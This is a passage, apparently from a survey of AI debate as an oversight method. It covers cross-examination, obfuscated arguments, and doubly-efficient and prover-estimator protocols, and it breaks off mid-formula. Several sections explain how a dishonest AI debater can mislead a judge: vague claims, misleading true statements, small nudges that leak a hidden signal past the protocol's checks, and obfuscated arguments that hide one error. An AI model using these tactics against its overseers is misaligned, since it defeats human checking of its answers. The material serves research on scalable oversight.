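Barnes and colleagues consider a computation of 2<sup>n</sup> steps whose state, the full contents of the computer's memory at one moment, is too long to write out. The dishonest debater claims a false final state and describes the halfway state briefly and ambiguously. In the first round, the honest debater can still work out which half of the computation to attack. The true starting state leads to one halfway state, the false final state requires another, and the two differ in at least one bit. The honest debater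 asks for the value of that bit and attacks whichever half conflicts with the answer.

After another round, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are also ambiguous. A huge number of readings of the middle state may fit the beginning and a huge number may fit the end, even if none fits both. Asking a manageable number of questions will not reveal which half is wrong.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can treat the copy saved at the start as if it had written out every state. The copy has a most likely answer for each bit of each state, and together these answers form an enormous record of the computation. The record ends in a false state, so it must contain an invalid step. After about n rounds of halving, the debate narrows to that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If the dishonest debater changes a bit to make the step look valid, the honest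 debater asks several starting copies about that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination extends debate to problems in NEXP because the debater must answer questions as though it had already written out a proof that is too long to write. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the technique as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate's current context and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use a form of cross-examination, a single-step check, to show how little a judge must read.

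The proof assumes that the honest debater can predict the copy's answers, since it can't ask about every bit. A reader of the OpenAI write-up doubted this assumption, because two copies of one model might each use their computation on their own side of the argument. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate results of the model's calculations, as well as the trained weights. The assumption matters far more for an argument with thousands of parts than for one ambiguous word, which the honest debater can ask about before choosing an attack.

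### Substitutes for human debaters

Human debaters can't be copied, so they replay part of the debate when an answer surprises the questioner. To keep surprises rare, they tell each other as much as possible in advance about how they would answer questions. When a debate runs to the end without another surprise, each debater could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as a commitment. In principle, the replays could take exponentially long.

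In the version with two players on each side, A and B debate while their partners, A* and B*, wait outside. A and B write notes on what their statements mean. Both debaters can read the notes, but the judge can't. If A suspects that B has adapted an answer to suit the moment, B* reads the debate and the notes up to the original statement and answers the same question. A* then reads everything and guesses which answer came from B*. If B is adapting answers, B's answers should differ from B*'s in a predictable direction, so A* should guess right more than half the time.

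Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version when they described it, and their readers found problems with it. The accusing team gains an advantage even if its accusation is baseless, because A* sees the whole debate. A partner who can predict how the debate will go could also match B's adapted answer. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions, with A winning whenever B and B* disagree. Another pointed out that B and B* could then always say yes. Randomly reversing the question for one of them would prevent this, but only if the reversed question still sounded natural. In Barnes and Christiano's later version, the partner answers the cross-examination questions, which gives debaters a reason to write clear notes.

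The puzzles could also be ambiguous. To keep debates from turning into arguments about the wording, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", a person who knew no more physics than the judge and explained what the puzzle meant. This person did not see the debate or know the answer.

### True statements that mislead

Cross-examination catches a debater who changes what a claim means, but a debater can also mislead the judge using only true claims. In the iceberg example, a debater could also say that submerged ice displaces water and that more ice is submerged after the air has escaped. Both claims are true, and together they suggest that the water will rise, but they leave out the 200 litres that the bubble displaced before the air escaped. Recursion requires the honest debater to pick a claim to dispute, and neither of these is false.

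Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to add a "meta-debate question" to every round: which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round? The honest debater can recurse into this question and argue that the two claims ignore the bubble. But this uses up a round, and the dishonest debater can reply with another misleading breakdown. The remedy therefore works only if the misleading part becomes easier to see as the debate narrows.

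Claims can also mislead when each is plausible but they can't all be true. Suppose the dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer is wrong. The honest debater is sure that at least one is false but doesn't know which. If it gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance both are true. Barnes and Christiano's rules therefore make each answer conditional on earlier ones. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

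Some claims are hard to call true or false. "The King of France is bald" is a standard example, since France has no king. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better. An honest debater can then answer that there is no king, and the judge can prefer that to a yes or a no. A reader of the earlier write-up gave the similar example of whether viruses are alive, which is hard to settle because "alive" is vague. The reader added that explaining the vagueness does not always help, because someone asking which of two actions is right still has to choose one.

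Language models seem to use some of these methods already, outside debate. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 decisions. They gave the model three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each decision, and asked for one neutral summary and one written for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it led them to put favourable facts earlier and soften the wording, for example by turning a maximum of $8,900 into "just $8,900". On a framing scale from −1 to 1, the goal moved the summaries 0.15 to 0.30 in its favour.

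The models in that study had no opponent. In a debate, an opponent could supply a missing fact in one sentence, but would find it harder to object to the word "just" or to a fact placed last, because neither is a false claim. So the methods these models preferred are the ones that recursion handles worst.

A debater can win a debate honestly and still mislead the judge about something other than the question being debated. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could win with many different true arguments, and it can choose ones that hint at neglected maintenance, which the judge is not asked to decide.

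They prove a version of this for the doubly-efficient protocol, in which one debater reports a probability for the outcome of each step in a computation and the other can challenge a report that is too far off. The reports come from random samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A debater can use this tolerance to send a signal by nudging every report slightly up if a hidden claim is true and slightly down if it is false. Nudges smaller than 1/(16d) have little effect on its chance of winning, where d is 150K, rounded up, and K measures how sensitive the computation is to errors. With T steps and nudges of size Δ, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ<sup>2</sup>T until the transcript reveals whether the hidden claim is true.

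With K = 1, the lowest value the theorem covers, the largest such nudge is about 0.0004. Ignoring constant factors, Δ<sup>2</sup>T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so the theorem matters mainly for very long computations. A debater choosing arguments in ordinary language has much more freedom, but the theorem does not measure how much.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge a steady drift over the last W reports, which catches nudges of 1/(d√W) or more. A debater defending a true claim then wins at most once in 150 debates if it nudges its reports by that much, and at least three times in five if it does not. Catching nudges as small as 1/(16d) would take a window of 256 reports, and the judge would have to re-estimate all 256 instead of one. The check also detects only an average drift, so a debater could avoid it by nudging half its reports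 up and half down, in a pattern that someone reading the transcript knew to look for.

### Objections to cross-examination

Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the ambiguity problem by changing the rules. Its evidence was the NEXP proof and several practical examples that the team found promising. The team also listed reasons the method might fail, and readers added others.

An opponent can use cross-examination against an honest debater by asking an obscure question. The reader who suggested yes-or-no questions noted that two honest partners might well disagree about a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if no one hears it. The machine version has a similar weakness, because the questioner can put a question to the debater's copies about ten times and choose which answer to quote. If an honest debater's copies give an odd answer 5% of the time,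 at least one of ten answers will be odd in about 40% of cases. Showing the judge all ten answers would make clear how uncommon the odd one is, but would give the judge more to read.

A dishonest debater can also be consistently vague. If every copy of it, asked whether C is true, replies that the question is badly framed, there is no contradiction to show the judge. Barnes and colleagues respond that the dishonest debater can then no longer use C in its own argument, because the honest debater can quote the reply. This works if the dishonest debater needs C, but it may need very few claims if the judge already finds its answer plausible. The judge also can't treat every refusal as evasion, because some questions really are badly framed. An honest debater should refuse to say whether the King of France is bald, for example, since France has no king.

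Training may also never settle down. A dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, even though the opponent is the same model too. Barnes and colleagues think that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to change. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, and teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they cannot secretly agree on one. If everyone plays at random, teammates match only a third of the time. A team that always plays rock will do much better until the other team learns to play paper, and the cycle continues from there.

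Random play is still a Nash equilibrium among the four players, because none of them can do better by changing strategy alone. This stability offers little assurance here, because copies of one model change together during training. Nash equilibria are also hard to find in team games generally. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that computing one is PPAD-complete when teammates share a goal but can't fully coordinate, which means there is no known efficient algorithm for it. Honest debaters should have less trouble, because their copies can coordinate by telling the truth and lose nothing if the opponent predicts their answers.

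The instruction to assume that one side is perfectly honest could also cause trouble early in training, when both debaters may be dishonest. Barnes and colleagues worried that a model that lies once may do no better than one that lies ten times, so training would not reward small improvements in honesty.

A reader replied that the debater who lies more often will usually be the first to get caught. If one debater tells a detectable lie in 10% of its statements and the other in 30%, and a coin toss decides ties, the more honest one wins about 77% of the time. Training would then favor honesty, but only if the judge punishes lies on minor points. A debater about to lose on such a point will argue that it is irrelevant, and the lie will go unpunished if the judge agrees.

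## Obfuscated arguments: errors that neither debater can find

Cross-examination makes a debater commit to what a claim means, but that doesn't help when every claim is already clear and neither debater knows which one is false. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could often build such arguments, even under rules that dealt with evasion and ambiguity. They had not found a solution.

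Barnes explained the hope behind debate to Filan by describing an argument as a tree, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. The opponent follows one path down the tree, looking for a flawed claim at the bottom. If it finds none, the judge can trust the whole tree after reading only that path. That conclusion is sound only if the opponent can tell which branches lead to flaws.

### What counts as an obfuscated argument

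In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano add three conditions:

1. A small number of faulty steps make the argument invalid.
2. The argument is so large that an unguided search will probably miss them.
3. Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A person can be sure that an argument fails without knowing where. For example, someone reading a clever proof that 1 = 2 knows it is wrong before they notice the division by zero.

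Obfuscated arguments differ from ambiguous ones. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater knew exactly how the ambiguous word "displacement" was misleading the judge but couldn't make the judge see it. Questioning a saved copy of the opponent doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the copy can't identify the false step either. An argument can be long without being obfuscated. If the opponent has found the error on page 412 of a thousand-page proof, recursion will reach that page in a few rounds.

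Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language can often create such situations on purpose, and that the result looks much like honest play.

### A number that is hard to factor

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the two primes. The debate is about whether the number has any prime factors smaller than itself.

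The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The debater defends the test in two steps, arguing first that a lemma is true and then that the lemma implies the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and also argues in two steps, first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and then that it has none above X.

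The example needs a small correction because one of RSA-2048's two prime factors lies below its square root and the other lies above it. If the dishonest debater's claims cover the whole range, the honest debater can always name a false one. If both claims stop at the square root, exactly one is false, and the dishonest debater can choose X so that each looks equally likely to be false.

The honest debater now knows that one claim is false but not which one. A debater who could always find the false claim could also factor the number, since about 1,024 correct answers, each halving the range, would identify the smaller prime. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest proof, that one of its two steps must be wrong but it is hard to say which. However far the debaters expand either argument, they reach a statement that one calls true and the other calls very probably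 true.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, extends the example by cutting the range into many intervals. One debater claims that none of them contains a factor, and the other has to check them all.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in a real debate. Checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so a capable opponent should be able to find any error in the proof. Failing to find a factor of the number is not evidence that it has none. The honest debater could probably explain this difference to the judge, and a developer could ban arguments of this type. The worry is about arguments that look more ordinary. Mathematicians have sometimes believed a wrong proof for years, so experts can miss an error even in a field where every step is supposed to be explicit.

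### Building the argument from even chances

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for defending an answer that may be false. The debater looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must be substantial enough to support the answer and should sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the process on each of these two claims.

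If the answer is wrong, either the sub-claim or the implication from it to the answer must be false. The error is in the implication if the sub-claim is true, and usually in the sub-claim itself otherwise. Since the sub-claim is equally likely to be true or false, the opponent has no reason to attack one rather than the other.

Formal logic makes this exact. The statement "P ⇒ Q" (P implies Q) is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend F, which is false, and picks a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true. The argument is then A, and A ⇒ F. To defend these two claims, the debater picks two more propositions with even odds, B and C, and makes four claims:

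- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(1.1) and (1.2) together imply A, and (2.1) and (2.2) together imply A ⇒ F. If A is true, then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true. But A ⇒ F is false, so the error is in the second pair. If C is true, (2.1) is false because its premise is true and its conclusion is false. If C is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false. When A is false, the same reasoning shows that the error is in the first pair, and which of the two is false depends on B.

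| A | Deciding proposition | The one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |

Each row has a probability of one quarter. The debater can split every claim again in the same way, using a new proposition each time. A true claim always splits into two true ones, and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten levels there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree and exactly one is false, so an opponent who chooses at random at each level has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

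The construction depends on the honest debater's ignorance. If the honest debater could judge each of the ten propositions along the path with 90% accuracy, it would reach the false claim about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). At 60% accuracy, it would do so only 0.6% of the time. So a dishonest debater needs many propositions that seem relevant to the question but about which its opponent knows almost nothing.

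An argument with more errors is easier to catch, but a debater can catch it reliably only if it has a large number of them. In the debate about counting primes, suppose that Bob can't count them himself and knows only that Alice's total is 64 too high. The debaters must halve the range ten times to reach a stretch of numbers short enough for the judge to check. If Alice spreads the excess evenly, each half of the range contains 32 errors, and Bob can safely pick either. Each further choice discards half of the remaining errors, so after six choices only one is left. Bob then has to guess correctly four times in a row, which gives him one chance in 16. He could be sure of catching an error only if all 1,024 stretches contained one.

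### Why the judge can't tell these from honest arguments

Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge often can't recognise obfuscated arguments, and so can't simply reject them, because a dishonest debater can say the same things about an honest argument that an honest debater says about an obfuscated one.

Checking individual steps does little to help the judge tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also correct. If the dishonest debater uses the even-odds construction from the first split onwards, the tree for a false claim has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and only one of them is false. The judge would have to check 512 of them for an even chance of finding it.

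The debaters' statements don't settle it either. In both cases, one debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust the argument, the other says there is probably a flaw, and neither can point to one.

Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, can be long and need every part to hold, so the judge can't reliably tell them apart by their shape. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics problems, and each had already reached about 30 claims with less than half the tree expanded. Where the debaters disagreed about a claim at the bottom of the tree, the probabilities they gave it were at most a few percentage points apart, with one side at about 100% and the other at 96%. That gap matters because if 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, all 30 will be right only 29% of the time, compared with 74% if each has a 99% chance. To side with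 the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasons that led the debater to its answer, so a judge might try to reject any argument that the debater doesn't rely on. This would penalise honest experts too. A physicist may reach an answer through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson can't check, and then have to build a longer argument without them.

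The remaining explanation, which worked for RSA-2048, is that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. This is the most doubtful part of the case, because an honest debater can sometimes make that argument. Barnes and Christiano list three ways it can fail. The claim may be false, the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or the debater may know it only from experience that can't be conveyed in a debate.

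Barnes gave Filan an example of the third kind, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all its training data. The judge would have to go back through that data to check this, and could not do so every time such a claim came up.

### Three possible replies

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could justify the accusation. The evidence may be only a feeling, gained from solving many physics problems, that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. The dishonest debater can make the same accusation against a long honest argument, so the judge still has to decide which of two experts to believe. A debate about obfuscation should work best where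 the debaters can explain why one kind of problem is harder than another, as with factoring.

Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then read and quote from the other's argument. If the honest debater called a passage unsupported, the opponent would have to quote the sentences that support it. Barnes and Christiano accepted that this works and said it was close to how they would expect to run debate in practice. If an argument contains 1,024 written claims, the honest debater can read them all and find the false one. But the method works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and debate was meant to handle longer ones. Barnes and Christiano also point out that if the debaters can write everything out, the developer could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate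 human checkers read every step.

The remaining option is to distrust arguments that a single mistake would overturn. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that rests on a majority of published papers. If the claim is false and Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support it, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching the error with a single check. If she says that only 50 of 99 do, one wrong paper is enough to overturn the result, and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%. An argument in which every step must hold is just as fragile. It is therefore reasonable to ask Alice for a better argument, especially when each step involves a fuzzy human judgment.

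The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires stable arguments, meaning ones that small errors in the sub-claims don't overturn, so the judge will sometimes reject a correct answer. For some problems, a debater can efficiently break the question into parts that it can solve, but every efficient way of doing so is unstable. The protocol rejects all of these arguments, including the true ones, because it can't distinguish them from false arguments of the same form. Training should encourage debaters to look for a stable argument where one exists, but a correct answer will lose if there isn't one.

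### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

Obfuscated arguments led Barnes and Christiano to give up hope of settling problems in PSPACE or NEXP with realistic debaters and fall back to MA, where one party has to write out the whole proof.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how recursion loses its advantage. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 1,000 steps that make sense to it but not to a person, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The full argument has a million steps. With recursion, the first debater writes its 1,000 steps, the opponent picks the faulty one, and the first debater expands only that one, so it writes only 2,000 steps in total. But the first debater's steps can also be answers to questions that neither model can solve. If exactly one of the 1,000 answers is wrong and the opponent can't tell which, the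 opponent has to ask for every step to be expanded, which brings the total back to a million.

A cleverer search would not help much. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that an opponent and a judge working together would need at least 820 human judgments to decide correctly 90% of the time whether a ten-level argument like the one above holds. Such an argument has only 1,024 claims at the bottom. The bound would not apply if the opponent knew something about where the error is from another source.

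Debate is still useful for some arguments that are too long for an unaided person to check. According to Barnes and Christiano, the judge can trust an argument if a random search would probably find a flaw in it. This holds if the argument is small enough, or if it fails only when it contains many flaws. "Small" means small compared with the computation used in training, so the argument could still be very long by human standards.

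Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind. An expert can often be 90% confident in an answer for good reasons, yet be unable to write down in a reasonable time an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. They expect the same difficulty in iterated amplification, a related method that breaks questions into sub-questions for copies of a model to answer. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument there is a breakdown that includes sub-questions the model can't answer.

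### How common the problem is

The constructions prove that obfuscated arguments exist, but it is much less certain how often a debater could use one on a question that people care about.

The main evidence that obfuscated arguments are common comes from the OpenAI physics trials. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they were studying. They published three of these arguments as trees, for the iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each tree, it was unclear at all the early branches which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without looking at every claim.

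This evidence has limits. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had done so systematically. The same reader noticed that in the problem with the ball, the honest debater had given the probabilities one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, whereas a better physicist might have known more. The honest debaters might also have found stronger arguments by using several independent lines of evidence. However, Barnes and Christiano suggested that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments and that models could be better at it.

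UK AISI calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for the claim that debate training reproduces the answers a fully expanded debate would give, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists them as an open problem. Both refer to the OpenAI work, so they don't add independent evidence about how often the problem occurs.

The best-known contrary finding comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in debates between people about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates. Of the roughly two dozen that went wrong, about one (4%) was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the available evidence.

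The setting probably explains much of this. An honest debater who has read the story can usually find and quote the passage that contradicts a lie, which shows where the error is. The physics debates had no such text to quote, and their judges couldn't question the debaters. Michael and colleagues point out these differences and warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. They add that on some questions the best play by both sides might produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow. Their result is good evidence that debates about a document can avoid the problem, but weak evidence about questions where experts rely on long chains of reasoning.

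Theory also gives a reason to expect obfuscated arguments to be less common than the constructions suggest. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* observed that the dishonest debater has to spread the probability of error over many claims. That is easy with prime factors but may be hard elsewhere, and the debaters may be able to tell when it is hard. For example, a lie about a translation might soon contradict itself. The reply was that weaker versions of obfuscated arguments are probably common in tasks such as finding the best option, where a debater gives its best answer so far and knows that more work might turn up a better one. In most of these cases, however, the opponent can win if it gets more computing time. Factoring is unusual because partial progress reveals almost nothing until the factor appears.

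Experiments with AI debaters have so far given only indirect evidence. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported that debate improved on consultancy in code, logic and mathematics, provided the judge was above a certain level of capability. If opponents could rarely locate errors in these subjects, debate should have helped much less. But the debaters were not trained to win, so nothing pushed them to discover obfuscated arguments.

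Google DeepMind trained its debaters on mathematics problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports bluffing, nitpicking and other ways of exploiting the judge, but no obfuscated arguments. However, the researchers describe their analysis of learned behaviour as partial, and the debates were not recursive, so they did not produce a large tree of arguments in which an error could go unnoticed.

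One of their side experiments comes closer to the question. They used the correct answers to train the critic in two ways. The version trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but the version trained to convince the judge of the true verdict improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge resisted changing its verdict or that its feedback was too noisy. A critic that can classify a solution as wrong but can't locate the error would also struggle to convince a judge, and the experiment did not separate these explanations. Asking the critic to mark the first wrong step and comparing its answer with an expert's could separate them.

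If the trained debaters really didn't use obfuscation, that may be because they had easier ways to win. Barnes and Christiano noticed this in free-text debates between people, where obfuscated arguments were less clearly useful because the dishonest debater could already be vague, change the subject or deliberately misread the opponent. Training against a weak judge offers similar shortcuts. A dishonest debater would have more reason to learn obfuscation under strict rules and a judge that is hard to fool, which are also the conditions a developer would want.

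## Debate rules designed against obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate requires the honest debater to say which sub-claim is false, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows. Theorists have tried two solutions. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out the whole argument and the other checks every step. In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true and doesn't have to identify the false one.

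### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, uses the example of a model that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but a developer can't pay experts to read every draft the model produces in training. If human judgments never varied, the debate would have three steps:

1. The first debater carries out the task and writes down the result of every step.
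2. The second debater repeats the work and names a step that it believes is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and decides whether it is correct.

Obfuscation fails here because each step is small enough to check on its own. If the conclusion is false, at least one step is wrong, and a debater who checks every step will find it. The honest debater does about as much work as performing the task once, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

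Real human judgments vary, so in the full version the first debater reports how likely a person is to answer "yes" at each step that needs a judgment. Each debater then supplies a random number without first seeing the other's, and the two numbers together decide which answer the debate carries forward. This prevents either debater from controlling the draw. The second debater can stop the debate at any step if it thinks the reported probability is wrong. The judge then puts that one question to people many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with the reported probability. If nobody stops the debate, the answer at the last step decides the outcome.

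Suppose a researcher asks a model to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. The model excludes one study and reports that 75% of people would agree it has such a flaw. If the opponent stops the debate there, human raters judge whether the study has a clear flaw. The model wins if about 75% of them say it does, so an honest debater doesn't have to present a close call as certain.

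The guarantee covers questions that people who followed the whole procedure would answer "yes" either more than two-thirds or less than one-third of the time. An honest first debater wins at least 60% of debates in the first case, and a dishonest one wins at most 40% in the second. A majority vote over about 70 debates raises the judge's accuracy to about 95%. The researchers also formalised the main theorem in Lean, a proof checker.

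The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the number of steps, but it does grow with the square of K, which measures how strongly errors in individual judgments affect the conclusion. When K is 1, the judge needs 192 × 150<sup>2</sup> × ln 100, or about 20 million, answers to the disputed question by the paper's formula, because the judge has to detect a report that is off by only about 0.0017. When K is 10, the judge needs 100 times as many. A practical version would need a much looser test.

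The debaters, however, must work through every step, so the argument must be short enough for an AI system to write out, even if no person could read it all. A careful person must also be able to judge each step. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The protocol does not help when a model reached its answer by a shortcut and would need trillions of steps to justify it in terms a person could follow.

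### Giving probabilities instead of naming the error

Prover-estimator debate brings recursion back. Its designers compare it to code review, where a reviewer often can't find the bug in a large program but can usually say which parts are likely to contain one and ask for tests. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) briefly describes the first version. The July 2026 revision of the full paper changed the scoring and the definition of stability after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem.

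The prover answers the question and defends the answer. The estimator only gives probabilities. Under the revised rules, a debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is "yes". The prover receives an opening payment in proportion to the probability that the estimator gave its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
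3. The estimator says how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. This implies a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses the difference. A prover who said "about right" gains and loses nothing.
5. The prover chooses one sub-claim for the next round, and the estimator's probability for it carries over.
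6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. The prover again predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and gains or loses the difference between the estimator's probability and the person's verdict, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards grow each round by a fixed factor, ρ, which the developer chooses in advance. The last round counts most because it is the only one where a person checks the estimator directly.

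After the initial payoff, the prover gains only by showing that the estimator's estimate is too high or too low. It cannot do this if neither of them can find the flaw in the argument.

### An example with three sub-claims

Suppose a prover claims that a program is correct because its three functions are all correct. A failed test has shown both models that exactly one function has a bug, but neither can tell which. A person can check one function.

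Under ordinary recursion, the opponent picks a function at random and finds the bug one time in three. The prover wins the other two-thirds of the debates with a claim that both models can identify as false.

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator starts by giving the program a 0% chance of being correct, so the prover's opening reward is zero. The estimator then says that exactly one of the three functions is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty. Each function therefore has a two-thirds chance of being correct, but there is no chance that all three are. This is consistent with the 0% estimate for the program, so the prover gains nothing in that round either.

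The prover now chooses a function for a person to check. If it says that two-thirds is too low, it gains 1/3 when the function is correct, which happens two-thirds of the time, and loses 2/3 when the function is faulty. Its average gain is (2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0. If it says that two-thirds is too high, the gains and losses swap, and the average is still zero. The prover therefore gains nothing on average by lying, and the estimator does not have to find the bug.

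Suppose the program is correct and the prover says so. With ρ set to 3 and a single split, the opening payment can be at most 1/9, the middle round has weight 1/3 and the last round has weight 1. An honest estimator gives 100% throughout and loses 1/9. A dishonest estimator could avoid the opening payment by saying that one function is faulty but it doesn't know which. The prover would then pick any function, say that its two-thirds probability is too low, and gain 1/3 when the person finds nothing wrong, so the estimator would lose three times as much by lying as by being honest.

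This depends on the choice of ρ. If the developer sets ρ to 1.5, the opening payment rises to 4/9, but the estimator can still pay only 1/3 by telling the same lie, so it does better by denying a true claim. A single faulty function would make the whole program faulty, so the estimator can dispute the program while being only slightly wrong about each function.

An argument with some redundancy doesn't have this weakness. Suppose the prover offers three separate pieces of evidence, any two of which would establish the conclusion. To deny the conclusion, the estimator has to predict that at least two of them fail. It must then give at least one of them a one-third chance or less of holding, and it incurs a penalty of at least 2/3 when a person checks that one.

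| Argument for a true claim | ρ | Estimator pays if honest | Estimator pays if it denies the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts must hold | 3 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| All three parts must hold | 1.5 | 4/9 | 1/3 |
| Any two of three are enough | 1.5 | 4/9 | 2/3 |

### Stability

The stability assumption measures these differences. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimate of each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If all three parts must hold, ρ is 3, because three separate 1% errors can add up to a 3% chance of a wrong conclusion. If any two are enough, ρ is 1.5, because the conclusion is wrong only when two errors occur at once, which 1% errors can make happen at most 1.5% of the time.

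Long chains of reasoning do badly on this measure. Under the revised definition, a claim that needs both of two sub-claims has a ρ of 2. After ten levels of such splits, the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and ρ<sup>10</sup> is also 1,024. The reward for honesty shrinks roughly in proportion to that number. The protocol can still accept such a chain if ρ is set high enough, but getting a useful training signal then takes about as many debates as it would if the opponent picked branches at random. Setting ρ low avoids those extra debates but in effect excludes mathematical proofs and other arguments in which every step must hold.

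A stable argument requires far fewer debates. In Li and colleagues' example, where two-thirds of the published papers back each claim, a five-level argument takes on the order of 1,024 debates. With 99 papers behind each claim, a random search for a single hidden error would take about 99<sup>5</sup>, or 9.5 billion, debates.

However, prover-estimator debate can't fully deliver this saving, because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of sub-claims. The theorem's bound on the estimator's work grows with 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about 134 million for nine. Stability is easier to achieve with many pieces of evidence, but the estimator can handle only a few at a time.

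Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the argument. Their construction takes majority votes at each step, a method John von Neumann devised for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Three studies that use the same faulty data set offer much less protection than three independent ones, and a judge who doesn't know the field may not notice the overlap.

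### One guarantee for true claims, another for false ones

When a claim is true, the prover is guaranteed to earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average against any estimator, however powerful, if the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim it raises and its argument is ρ-stable. Here d is the number of times the debate splits a claim.

The guarantee for false claims doesn't require stability. For any prover, there is an estimator that uses somewhat more computing power and keeps the prover's average earnings below

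(share of questions the prover answers correctly) × 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

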